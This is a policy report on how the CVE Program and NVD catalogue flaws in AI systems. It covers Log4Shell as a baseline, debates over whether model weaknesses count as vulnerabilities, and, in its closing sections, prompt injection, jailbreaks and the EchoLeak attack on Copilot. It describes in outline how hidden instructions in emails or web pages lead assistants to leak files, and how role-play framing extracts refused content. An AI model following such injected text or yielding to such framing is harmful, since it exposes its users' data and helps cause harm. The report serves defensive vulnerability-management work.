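# Cataloguing AI vulnerabilities in the CVE Program and the National Vulnerability Database

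## How a flaw gets a CVE identifier and an NVD entry

The international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives publicly known security flaws in software and hardware shared names, called CVE IDs. A CVE ID consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2021-44228. The programme publishes a short CVE Record for each ID, and the published records form the CVE List. The list held about 327,000 records in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies the records from that list. The NVD also enriches some records, which means adding a severity score, a type of weakness and product names that software can match automatically.

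Both catalogues date from 1999, and their builders had ordinary software bugs in mind. AI systems have such bugs too, but some of their weaknesses lie in what a model has learned rather than in a faulty line of code. This report examines how well the catalogues can record those weaknesses. It first follows an ordinary bug through the process, which makes it easier to see where the catalogues struggle.

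### One bug, from report to scanner

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write log messages. In 2021, it had a feature that searched each message for a special expression and fetched data from whatever server the expression named. If a server logged what people typed into a form, an attacker could enter such an expression and make the server download and run the attacker's code. The bug became known as Log4Shell.

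The CVE Program's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), the CVE Record for the Log4j flaw, credits Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team with finding it. A finder usually starts by reporting a flaw privately to the supplier, the company or project that maintains the product. The CVE Program's *Researcher Reservation Guidelines* place this step before any request for an ID. Publication then waits for a fix or a deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

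The ID comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs within a stated scope. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026. Many are suppliers covering their own products; others are national response teams, research groups or bug bounty firms. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, is a CNA, so it could assign an ID to its own bug. If the supplier is not a CNA, the request goes to a CNA of last resort. MITRE, a US non-profit that acts in this role, prefers the supplier to make the request, but it accepts one from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached, provided the claim looks unique and valid.

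Apache reserved CVE-2021-44228 on 26 November 2021 and published the record on 10 December. A reserved ID has no public details yet, and its record can later be published or rejected. CVE Board members discuss these three states in *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the programme's We Speak CVE podcast. Because Apache had reserved the ID early, its announcement and Cisco's advisory for its own products could use the same number on the day the news broke.

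Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, a record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the vulnerability (or explain that this is not yet known), describe the vulnerability in prose and link to at least one public reference. The CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of making the ID public, and preferably within 24. Apache's record predates these rules but has all four elements. It also lists the releases that contain the fix, which the rules only recommend.

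Apache rated the bug "critical" but gave no numerical score. The score now in the record comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds data to other organisations' records through a project described in its *Vulnrichment*. CISA also marked the bug as actively exploited.

A new CVE record usually appears in the NVD within an hour. Enrichment takes longer, and since April 2026 NIST has enriched only some records. For these records, according to the NVD, a staff member reads the linked references, searches the web for more, assigns a weakness type, adds a severity score if there is none, and lists the vulnerable products and versions. A colleague checks the result before it is published.

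Listing the affected products for Log4Shell took a lot of work because so many suppliers had built Log4j into other products. NVD's *CVE-2021-44228* includes products from Cisco, Siemens, Intel and Apple. NIST also revised the entry's Log4j versions more than once. In April 2022 it moved the upper end of one vulnerable range from just below version 2.15.0 to just below 2.17.1, and later moved it back.

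Such edits matter because customers rely on the NVD data in the last step. A company's scanner compares its inventory of installed software with the names and version ranges in the NVD, and raises an alert with the CVE ID for each match. The administrator looks up the ID, finds Apache's advisory and installs a newer release. While the range ran to 2.17.1, a scanner relying on NVD data would have flagged version 2.16.0, from which Apache had removed the dangerous feature. Apache's own record is not quite consistent either, since its prose says the problem runs "through 2.15.0" while its structured version field marks 2.15.0 as unaffected. It therefore took some effort to identify the affected versions even for a famous and well-understood bug with a cooperative supplier and numbered releases.

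### What the identifier does, and what four other schemes add

A CVE ID lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Oracle, Debian, Microsoft and Siemens each published something about Log4Shell, under different titles and for different products, and the shared ID, CVE-2021-44228, links those documents. The ID does not indicate how dangerous a flaw is, and a minor flaw in an obscure program gets an ID in the same format. Classification, severity and product matching come from separate schemes.

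The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake behind the individual flaws recorded in the CVE List. Apache filed Log4Shell under three types: deserialization of untrusted data (turning incoming data into program objects without adequate checks), uncontrolled resource consumption and improper input validation.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs a login and how badly confidentiality would suffer. CISA's answers for Log4Shell gave a score of 10.0 because an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over the network, without a login or any help from a victim. The attack could also seriously harm confidentiality, integrity and availability, and its effects could extend beyond the vulnerable component.

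Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) gives products structured names, and the NVD maintains the authoritative dictionary of them. One early release of Log4j is named `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.0:beta9:*:*:*:*:*:*`, where "a" stands for application and the next four fields hold the supplier, product, version and update.

A package URL (PURL) identifies a software package by its name, its version and the ecosystem that distributes it. For example, `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1` identifies a vulnerable release of Log4j's core component, distributed through Maven, a standard packaging system for Java.

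Apache's record has no CPE name or PURL. NIST added the CPE names, and such names are a good part of what customers get from the NVD.

### Who runs the catalogues and who pays

MITRE runs the CVE Program day to day, under rules that the CVE Board approves, and CISA is the program's sole sponsor. In April 2025, Board members received a memo about a possible break in MITRE's service. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), government partners acted promptly and prevented any interruption. A year later, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response at CISA, told a conference that the program's funding was secure, though Infosecurity Magazine reported that she declined to give specifics.

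The Computer Security Division of NIST, a US federal agency, produces the NVD. Both catalogues therefore depend on US government decisions, even though most CVE Records come from CNAs that do not work for the government.

### What can go wrong in an AI system

An AI product has at least two parts that matter for cataloguing. The model is the trained component, stored as a set of numerical weights. The AI application is the software that loads the model, feeds it input and acts on its output. In an email assistant, the model takes in text and produces text. The application controls which messages the model receives and whether its output can be used to send mail or only be shown on screen.

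Flaws in the application are often familiar. Some model file formats can carry executable code, for example, and an application that opens such a file carelessly will run it. That is deserialization of untrusted data again, one of the types under which Apache filed Log4Shell, and the developer can repair it with a new release. The less familiar kinds involve what the model learned, what it gives away or how it responds to input:

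- Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. An attacker edits web pages that a developer will later collect, and the resulting coding model recommends a malicious package.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. A model reads every stop sign correctly unless the sign has a small yellow sticker on it.
- An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered so that a model misjudges it. A malware author pads a file with harmless bytes until a detection model passes it as clean.
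- Model extraction is copying a model by questioning it. A competitor sends a paid service a great many queries and trains a rival model on the answers.
- Training-data leakage is the release of material the model has memorised. A chatbot completes half of an old email with a real person's telephone number.
- Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if the developer or user had written it. A web page contains a hidden line telling an assistant to send the user's files to a stranger, and the assistant does so.
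- A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Someone presents a request for weapon instructions as a scene in a play, and the model writes the scene.

The categories overlap: poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, and an attacker can use prompt injection to deliver a jailbreak. They also differ in where they could be fixed. Prompt injection closely resembles Log4Shell, because in both, text that should be treated only as data is treated as a command. Apache could remove the feature responsible for Log4Shell, but a language model has no separate feature to remove, because people use it to respond to instructions in text. The application's developer can still limit the damage, for instance by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends files. The developers of the model and the application may therefore each have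 only a partial fix.

This report covers flaws in AI systems, but news coverage also uses "AI vulnerability" for the many bugs that AI tools now find in ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had allegedly discovered thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing, and that it had found and combined several in the Linux kernel. A kernel bug found by AI still has versions, maintainers and patches, so such discoveries raise no new question about what a record should contain. They do add to a workload that was already growing, from an average of 132 new CVEs a day in 2025 to 174 in early 2026. A company such as Anthropic can appear in the process as the finder of a bug in somebody else's code or as the supplier of a flawed model.

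### What the process takes for granted

Log4Shell moved through the catalogues fairly smoothly because it had four properties, one or more of which AI flaws often lack.

A CVE Record has to identify an affected product, and MITRE warns people who request an ID that leaving out the product name or version may cause delays. But the supplier of a hosted service, which runs on the supplier's own servers, may replace the model behind it without changing the name customers see. The rules partly allow for this. A record can use dates to identify what was affected, and the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" marks records in which every known product exists only as a hosted service.

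Anyone with a vulnerable server and the right configuration could reproduce the defect by sending the expression. Many language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that works for the finder may fail when the supplier tries it. The CVE Program asks CNAs for "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability and does not require the flaw to be reproducible, but a CNA that cannot reproduce it has much less evidence to work with.

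The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE ID. CNAs decide whether they are dealing with one vulnerability or several partly by asking whether each could be fixed independently. If a public dataset is poisoned, it may be unclear who the supplier is, and even less clear what an independent fix would be once several developers have trained models on it.

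Users could fix the Log4Shell flaw by installing an update. Where an update existed, CISA's instruction to federal agencies, which the NVD entry reproduces, required them to either apply it or remove the software. Users of a hosted chatbot have no update to install. Someone who has downloaded a model and trained it further can replace it, but a corrected version of the original model will not repair the modified copy.

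Of these conditions, identifying a product is compulsory, while listing fixed versions is only recommended. CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. A CNA may not reject a flaw merely because the product uses AI, since the rules list artificial intelligence and machine learning among the technologies that cannot be the sole basis for an assignment decision. A CNA can still conclude that a report does not describe a vulnerability, meaning an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.

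## Deciding whether an AI flaw counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's current rules define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". It is unclear whether the second part restates the first or widens it. This rarely matters for ordinary software, because a bug that lets a stranger run code on a server fits both parts, but it can decide whether an AI flaw counts as a vulnerability. "Behaviors" is a good word for what goes wrong in a model, but hardly anyone has written down the policy that the behaviour is supposed to violate.

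### The definition, element by element

An AI application is clearly a product. A model that a supplier releases for download with a name and version number seems to be one too, and a record can identify what is affected down to a single component or function. CNAs should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available, which excludes a model that a company trained for its own use and never released. It is less clear whether training data counts as a product. A public dataset has a name and often a maintainer, but it does nothing until someone trains a model on it, and the harm then appears in that person's model.

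The definition covers "an instance" of a weakness, which separates the CVE List from the CWE list of weakness types. "Language models tend to follow instructions in the text they read" describes a type, while "This email assistant forwards the user's files when an incoming message contains an instruction to do so" describes an instance. The particular message an attacker sends is an exploit, and a supplier that blocks only that message has not necessarily removed the weakness.

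Somebody must also be able to exploit the weakness. Under the rules, a condition should not count if it has no security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, making a target less available, or violating security policy in some other way. This excludes many complaints about AI. When a chatbot invents a court case, the answer is wrong, but no attacker gains anything. The same kind of mistake can become exploitable, though. If a coding assistant regularly invents the same package name, an attacker can register that name, put malware in the package and wait for people to install it. A CNA therefore has to judge a report by what a third party could do with the error, rather than by the kind of error the model made.

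Confidentiality is easy to apply, because a model that repeats a telephone number it has memorised is leaking data in the ordinary sense. Availability is not much harder, although brute-force flooding does not normally count. Integrity is more difficult. It usually means that nobody has changed data or code without permission. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data does change the model's weights, if indirectly, but one who pads a malware file to evade detection only causes the detection model to give a wrong answer. The definition can be read either way on whether a wrong answer is a loss of integrity. Counting it would make nearly every classifier vulnerable, since none is right about every input, while excluding it would mean that a detector any attacker can fool at will has no vulnerability.

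### A policy that nobody wrote

A security policy can be implicit. People who install a logging library assume that log messages won't run code, so Apache didn't need to publish a rule against it. Software developers decide what each function should do, so people can usually compare a function's behavior with its documentation or with common expectation.

The developers of a model specify much less. They choose the training data and an objective, and training determines the model's response to any given input. No document gives the right output for every possible input, and machine learning is useful largely because nobody can write one.

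A CNA therefore has to look for the policy elsewhere, and the best place is the application's permissions. If customers may not read each other's mail, an assistant that reads one customer's mail out to another has violated a security policy, whether or not a model was involved. A supplier's public claims can also serve as a policy. The rules on physical attacks already allow for this, since such an attack does not normally count unless a "specific security feature, supported claim, or policy" defends the product against it. By analogy, a supplier that advertises an assistant as never sending mail without approval has stated a policy that a researcher can test.

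Violations of usage rules are harder to classify. Many suppliers forbid people to use their models for help with weapons, so a user who obtains such help has violated a policy. Whether that is a *security* policy is debatable, because the instructions could lead to great harm without affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anything. A CNA might accept the case if it reads the second half of the definition on its own, but would probably refuse it if it reads the two halves together.

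Relying on claims also gives suppliers a reason to make none. The programme has recently moved away from claims in one respect. Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, getting past a detection system did not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". Under the current rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique does not count unless, for example, the technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Suppliers can no longer avoid this test by making no claims, but the rules give no figure for how many attacks a filter must miss before it is ineffective rather than just imperfect.

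The new guidance on default settings may prove more useful for AI products. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it introduces undocumented, "surprising, or unexpected security behavior", but they may excuse defaults that are well documented and widely known. An assistant that by default can run commands without asking could fall under this rule, and a CNA could decide that without a theory of how the model should respond to text. The CNA would still have to judge what surprises users, who have had little time to form expectations of AI assistants. The rules also allow CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities when attitudes change, and give the example of plain-text protocols, which people once accepted.

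### Two definitions written by legislators

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 was a US Senate bill that Congress did not pass. It would have defined an "artificial intelligence security vulnerability" as a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit to subvert, without authorisation, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The bill named data poisoning, evasion attacks, privacy-based attacks and abuse attacks as example techniques. Evasion means the use of adversarial inputs. In NIST's terminology at the time, an abuse attack plants false information in a source, such as a web page, that an AI system later reads.

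Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, lists AI vulnerabilities but does not define the term. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

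Some cases fall under one of the three texts and not the others:

- A company trains a model to detect fraud in its own accounts and never releases it, and a thief finds a way to disguise payments. The bill's definition would cover this, because it mentions evasion and does not require a public product. The CVE rules would exclude it, and the EU provision would apply only if the system were high-risk.
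- A high-risk model fails badly under certain conditions without any attacker. Only "model flaws" in the EU list could cover that. Even this is uncertain, because the Act does not define the term and the same paragraph opens with attempts by unauthorised third parties to interfere with a system.
- An email containing hidden instructions makes an assistant send out files from a company's shared drive. The CVE definition covers this comfortably, since it does not matter whose confidentiality suffers. The bill's definition concerns the confidentiality "of an artificial intelligence system", and the shared drive is arguably not part of one.

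The CVE definition is also the only one of the three that mentions a violated policy. Both legislative texts, however, explicitly mention adversarial inputs, so a CNA that adopted either of them would not need to decide whether a wrong answer is a loss of integrity. Neither text binds CNAs when they decide on an ID, but together they show that drafters in Washington and Brussels were willing to treat a model's susceptibility to crafted input as a vulnerability, which the narrow view does not.

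### The case for keeping models out

NVIDIA, which makes chips and AI software, made the fullest case for the narrow view in 2025. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* divides proposed CVEs for models into three groups. Some describe faults in the surrounding software, such as careless session handling, and NVIDIA would assign these to that software. Others describe tampered weights or poisoned datasets, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply-chain security. The rest describe statistical properties such as memorisation, bias and susceptibility to adversarial inputs, which NVIDIA does not consider vulnerabilities.

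For any proposed CVE, the company would ask two questions:

1. Has the model failed at the inference it was built to perform, and does that failure breach a security property? (Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output.)
2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users to identify and remedy it, or would the ID merely restate a class of attack that applies to all models?

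NVIDIA answers no to both questions "in almost all cases", because most attacks exploit normal inference. A competitor who copies a model by querying it receives ordinary answers, and the fault lies with a service that allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail with each answer. A model that completes a memorised record is also behaving as expected, and the system around it is responsible for limiting the leak. A model that misreads a doctored stop sign applies its weights as trained, and the application should have detected or contained the hostile input.

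The company compares this with blind SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database commands from what visitors type. An attacker types fragments of commands and extracts the contents of the database one bit at a time. The database executes every command correctly. The flaw is in the website, so a CVE for the website leads to a repair and one for the database would not.

The practical side of this argument is strong. An administrator who receives an alert that crafted inputs can fool her model has no better version to install, because every replacement can be fooled too. Nor does the alert identify which part of her system to change. If the alert were about the application, she could install a release that limits queries or asks for approval before sending files. If her scanner raised an alert about crafted inputs for every model on every machine, she would soon ignore them all.

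The theoretical side is weaker. Log4Shell also involved software that worked as designed, since Apache had added the dangerous feature on purpose. NVIDIA could reasonably reply that users wanted a logger, and that a logger which runs a stranger's code has failed at its job, but the same reasoning applies to models. Inference never fails if its intended function is to turn inputs into outputs, but if that function is to recognise stop signs, it fails every time the sticker works. The answer to NVIDIA's first question therefore depends on how somebody describes the function, which is again the problem of the missing specification.

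NVIDIA's own exception supports the same conclusion. The company accepts that deliberate poisoning may justify a CVE where it leaves a reproducible backdoor in specific weights. But a backdoored model also applies its weights as trained, so if normal inference ruled out a CVE for the misread stop sign, it would rule one out for the backdoor too. The backdoor differs in that an attacker put it there and users can identify the affected file. These differences mostly concern the second question.

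The comparison with databases also holds better for some attacks than for others. Websites can use parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so it is fair to blame a website that doesn't. A service that wants to prevent copying can likewise limit queries and give less detailed answers. There is no equally dependable way to make a language model treat text purely as data. A developer who takes every known precaution may still be exposed, so it is less clear that the flaw belongs to the application alone.

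NVIDIA uses a narrower standard than the CVE Program does. Its summary of the CVE definition leaves out the part about behaviours and policy. It also describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", although CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists.

### The case for naming the danger anyway

Defenders use a CVE ID first to name a problem and then to find a patch. Those who favor a broad definition of a vulnerability think the need for a name is enough to justify an ID, because people who run AI systems have to discuss a known danger whether or not the model behaves as designed.

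Yonatan Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, writes in *No CVE, no problem?* that without shared names, findings about AI systems scatter across blogs, code repositories and individual advisories, and suppliers label the same problem differently. Security teams then struggle to remove duplicates, compare severity or automate their priorities, and scanners lack the information to detect the problem. His example is seven issues in ChatGPT that might have leaked personal data, of a kind that typically gets no CVE ID. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* reaches a similar conclusion and favours bringing new AI vulnerability standards into trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program.

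Both companies sell security products and would benefit from a larger catalogue. Keller also does not measure the delay he attributes to missing identifiers. Still, the mechanism he describes is plausible, and the programme's rules partly support the wide view. Under those rules, CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm or if other parties need to act *or assess their risk*. A hospital that learns of a dangerous property in a model can decide not to use the model for a certain task, even if nobody can repair it.

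Before chatbots were common, Spring, Galyardt, Householder and colleagues (2020) ran a thought experiment in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* in which flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. They followed the consequences through six areas of vulnerability management: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. They also treated machine-learning algorithms separately from model objects, the particular trained models that algorithms produce. They found that academic researchers knew the flaws in the algorithms well but had no clear way to communicate them to the people who deploy and manage such systems. CVE IDs might provide one, and might introduce the researchers to the concerns of operational security. This argument rests on a hypothetical case and isn't evidence that identifiers speed anything up. It does add a benefit that NVIDIA doesn't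 consider, that an ID can inform people who would otherwise never hear of the flaw.

One difficulty with the wide view is that a name helps only if people agree on what it refers to. Keller himself points out that the cause of an AI failure may lie in the weights, document retrieval, tool-calling logic, dataset or hosting. If two researchers report different prompts that produce similar leaks, somebody has to decide whether they have found one flaw or two. An ID for "this chatbot can leak data" would group unrelated reports under one number without helping defenders compare them.

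### Whether "true of all models" is a good reason to refuse

Much of the disagreement is over NVIDIA's second question. NVIDIA argues that any model with unrestricted access is open to extraction, adversarial queries and similar attacks, so an ID for one model would single it out for something it shares with all the others. This seems right as an objection to giving every model its own ID for every kind of attack, because thousands of near-identical CVE Records would add little to one entry in the CWE list.

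The generality of a flaw is a weak reason to issue no ID at all, because the CVE Program has catalogued general flaws before. Its rules cite CVE-2004-2761, which concerns MD5, an algorithm for computing short fingerprints of data. Advances in computing made MD5 insecure although the algorithm had not changed, and the weakness was present wherever people used it. The program also has a rule for products that are affected because they use another product's functionality or specification. Each known vulnerable implementation gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification; otherwise, a single ID covers them all. It is uncertain whether "following instructions in text" is functionality in this sense, but where a flaw is universal and unavoidable, the rule leads to one ID rather than none.

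Machine learning also has a precedent for cataloguing a general flaw once, without an entry for every model. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University published a single vulnerability note, under its own number VU#425163, on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights step by step. The note warned that attackers could make such classifiers give wrong answers.

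NVIDIA's supporters could answer that people had replacements for MD5, whereas nobody can switch to a model that no input will fool. This makes a general record less valuable, but it could still help people decide which uses to avoid. The claim that all models share these weaknesses is also less solid than it sounds. All large models may memorise some of their training data, but only one of them may repeat a certain company's password. Models may share a type of weakness but differ widely in how much effort an attacker needs to exploit it. And if one supplier finds a reliable defence, not all models will have the weakness, and users of those that do will want to know.

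A weakness that all models share is therefore better described once, as a type in the CWE list, than repeated for each model. But the fact that all models share it is a poor reason to reject a report of a flaw in a specific product that gives an attacker specific data or access.

### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program has been trying to settle these questions since 2024. Its AI Working Group grew out of a session on AI at VulnCon, a vulnerability management conference. The *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 12 June record a proposal for a temporary group to discuss AI. By August the group was meeting regularly, but a Board member pointed out that the Board had never voted on it or seen a charter.

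The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August list four topics. Ordinary vulnerabilities in AI tools seemed straightforward to the group. It was less sure whether poor output is a vulnerability, whether applying a model trained on medical conditions to business problems is one, and how to handle versions of services that change daily. The definition largely answers the questions about output and misuse. Poor output that nobody can exploit has no security impact, and an organisation that uses a medical model for business problems has chosen the wrong tool. Versioning affects what a record contains more than whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. The four topics did not include the harder cases, in which an attacker gains something from a model that behaves normally.

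In December 2024 the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. According to the CVE Program's minutes, a Board member warned that outside organisations might shape the scope of AI CVEs if the programme did not define it soon. In early January, according to the CVE Program, the group was drafting a statement of the programme's position to guide messages to CNAs once the Board agreed.

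The survey asked members for their general views and for the specific cases in which they would assign an ID, but it did not produce agreement. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January describe "surprisingly mixed results" but give no figures or list of cases, so it is unclear whether members disagreed about principles or about a few odd examples. Still, the members had volunteered to work on the subject and knew the rules. If they could not agree, CNAs with less interest in AI are unlikely to decide such cases consistently. The group was also still clarifying basic terms, including the distinctions between models, systems, architectures and parameters.

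The group's next product was a playbook. At the end of April 2025, the CVE Program recorded that a first draft was due for review on 12 May, together with a proposal for AI tags on CVE Records. On 1 October the Board discussed a draft for organisations that release AI-enabled products. According to the CVE Program, the draft covered issues such as prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files, and was meant to clarify when such flaws should get CVE IDs. The group stressed that most issues come from applications, not the models inside them. Participants asked for precise guidance on the difference between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

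The group's statement that "most issues arise in applications" resembles NVIDIA's position but is weaker, because it still allows IDs for the remaining flaws in models. Keller's account of the group's early conclusions also suggests a middle position. He reports that the group would generally refuse cases of prompt injection that only get past detection, but could accept those that expose personal data or reveal hidden functionality.

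The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook as of October 2026. On 29 October 2025, it noted that participants in an autumn workshop for CNAs wanted deeper coverage of AI-related vulnerabilities, but it did not mention the playbook. Its minutes for 21 January 2026 do not mention the playbook either. The rules that took effect in August 2026 changed the treatment of default settings and imperfect defences, but their revision history lists no change made specifically for AI. Two years after the group began, CNAs still apply general rules to these cases.

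### A procedure that a CNA could apply

A CNA could take the existing rules and the disputed points in this order:

1. Can you name a product that is or was publicly available? If not, refuse the ID. Refuse it also if the report concerns general-purpose malware, or a flaw that somebody built in deliberately for teaching or research. The parties agree on this step.
2. Does the supplier accept that a vulnerability exists? If so, you should normally agree and assign an ID. The parties have no quarrel with this rule, although it gives suppliers a good deal of influence over what counts.
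3. Could somebody use the behaviour to obtain data, access or control, to deny service, or to violate some other security policy? If the only complaint is that the output is wrong, biased or unhelpful, refuse. *The parties disagree about adversarial inputs,* because they disagree about whether a wrong answer that an attacker has brought about is a loss of integrity.
4. Would a change to the application or framework close the route? If so, assign the ID to that software. NVIDIA, the working group and advocates of the wide view can all accept this, and it should settle many reports.
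5. If not, which policy does the behaviour violate? Look at the application's permissions, then at the supplier's documentation and claims, then at what users could reasonably expect. *The parties disagree about violations of rules of use alone,* where no data or system suffers.
6. Does the report show only that somebody got past an imperfect defence? If so, refuse, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. *The line between imperfect and ineffective is open to dispute.*
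7. Does the flaw affect an identifiable model or product in a particular way, or all models alike? If it is particular, assign an ID. If it is general, *the narrow view is to stop here, and the wide view is to give the danger a single name.*
8. Are you still unsure? Consult other CNAs and people who know the flaw. If that does not settle the matter, the rules favour assignment, so that people can identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue. *NVIDIA's concern about noise tells against this default,* but it is the programme's present rule.

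## Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Each time an AI application calls a language model, it assembles a single piece of text called the prompt. For an email assistant, the prompt might contain the developer's instructions, the user's request and the ten latest messages in the inbox. The model reads all of it as one sequence of tokens (words and parts of words) and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. If a stranger sent one of the ten messages, its text reaches the model in the same way as the developer's instructions.

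### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. It gives the example of recruitment software that prompts a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, with the CV added after the instructions. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may do so.

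SQL injection, which is almost 30 years old, looks much the same. A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the website asks for a name and the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the database cannot tell where the name ends. A parameterised query solves this. The website sends the command with a gap in it, such as `SELECT * FROM candidates WHERE name = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats the text as a name to look up, whatever the text contains.

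A prompt has no such gap. The developer can mark off the CV and tell the model that the marked text is data, but the marks and the warning are just more tokens. According to David C, researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, and mark data more clearly. These methods can make an attack harder, but they all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

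This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof. Prompts don't label French words as French either, yet models rarely confuse French with English. A model might learn to recognise instructions from the wrong party about as well. But there would still be exceptions, and an attacker can keep rewording her message until she finds one.

David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot repair this one and should instead limit what it can do. He favours a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. Under this rule, an assistant could not open confidential files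 while reading a stranger's email. Ordinary code should enforce such limits, since a prompt can make the model ignore them. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

The NCSC has since given similar advice on agents, which are systems in which a model plans and acts through software tools with little supervision. In May 2026 it co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which warns that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of language models and advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the NCSC called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. These measures limit the damage a misled agent can do.

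If David C is right, suppliers cannot list a version in which the model's susceptibility ends, but they can list the version in which they added a check or removed a permission.

### Whose boundary is crossed

People use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), for example, lists a well-known role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT as a prompt injection. For cataloguing, who wrote the input and who is harmed by it matter more than its wording.

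In a plain jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to give an answer the supplier trained it to refuse. This breaks the supplier's usage rules, and the answer may help the user hurt somebody. But the user has not gained access to any restricted data or system, so no security boundary has been crossed, and CNAs seldom have a reason to assign an ID. OpenAI (2025), for example, assigns IDs only to technical security vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data, which a forbidden answer does not do by itself.

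A user can also write text that overrides the instructions of an application's developer, which is called direct prompt injection. If a customer gets a shop's chatbot to print its hidden instructions, the customer crosses a boundary set by the shop, but it is hardly a security boundary unless the instructions contain a secret. Direct injection becomes serious when the application can access more than the user can. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026), an advisory from Amazon's cloud business, concerns tools that store an agent's memories. A single field separated customers' memories, and the model could set it. A user who got the model to enter another customer's value could presumably have read that customer's memories. Amazon assigned an ID but classified the flaw as an access-control problem, so a search of the catalogue for "prompt injection" might well miss it.

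An attacker using indirect prompt injection may have no account. The attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page for someone else's application to read. This crosses the security boundary of the person or organisation whose data and tools the application can use, and CNAs do issue CVE IDs for it. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a database that republishes CVE Records, listed 19 records citing CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection, as of mid-October 2026.

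Some cases fall between direct and indirect injection. In CVE-2026-96893, someone with a GitLab account could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly run commands under other users' names. The attacker would be a legitimate user of the software, but the victims would be her colleagues. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, assigned the ID itself and did not have to decide whether the injection was direct or indirect.

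### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works across Microsoft's office programs and can read the emails and files available to its user. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain confidential material from those emails and files by sending the user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot drew on that email to answer a later question from the user, it could send the material to the outsider without the user clicking on anything.

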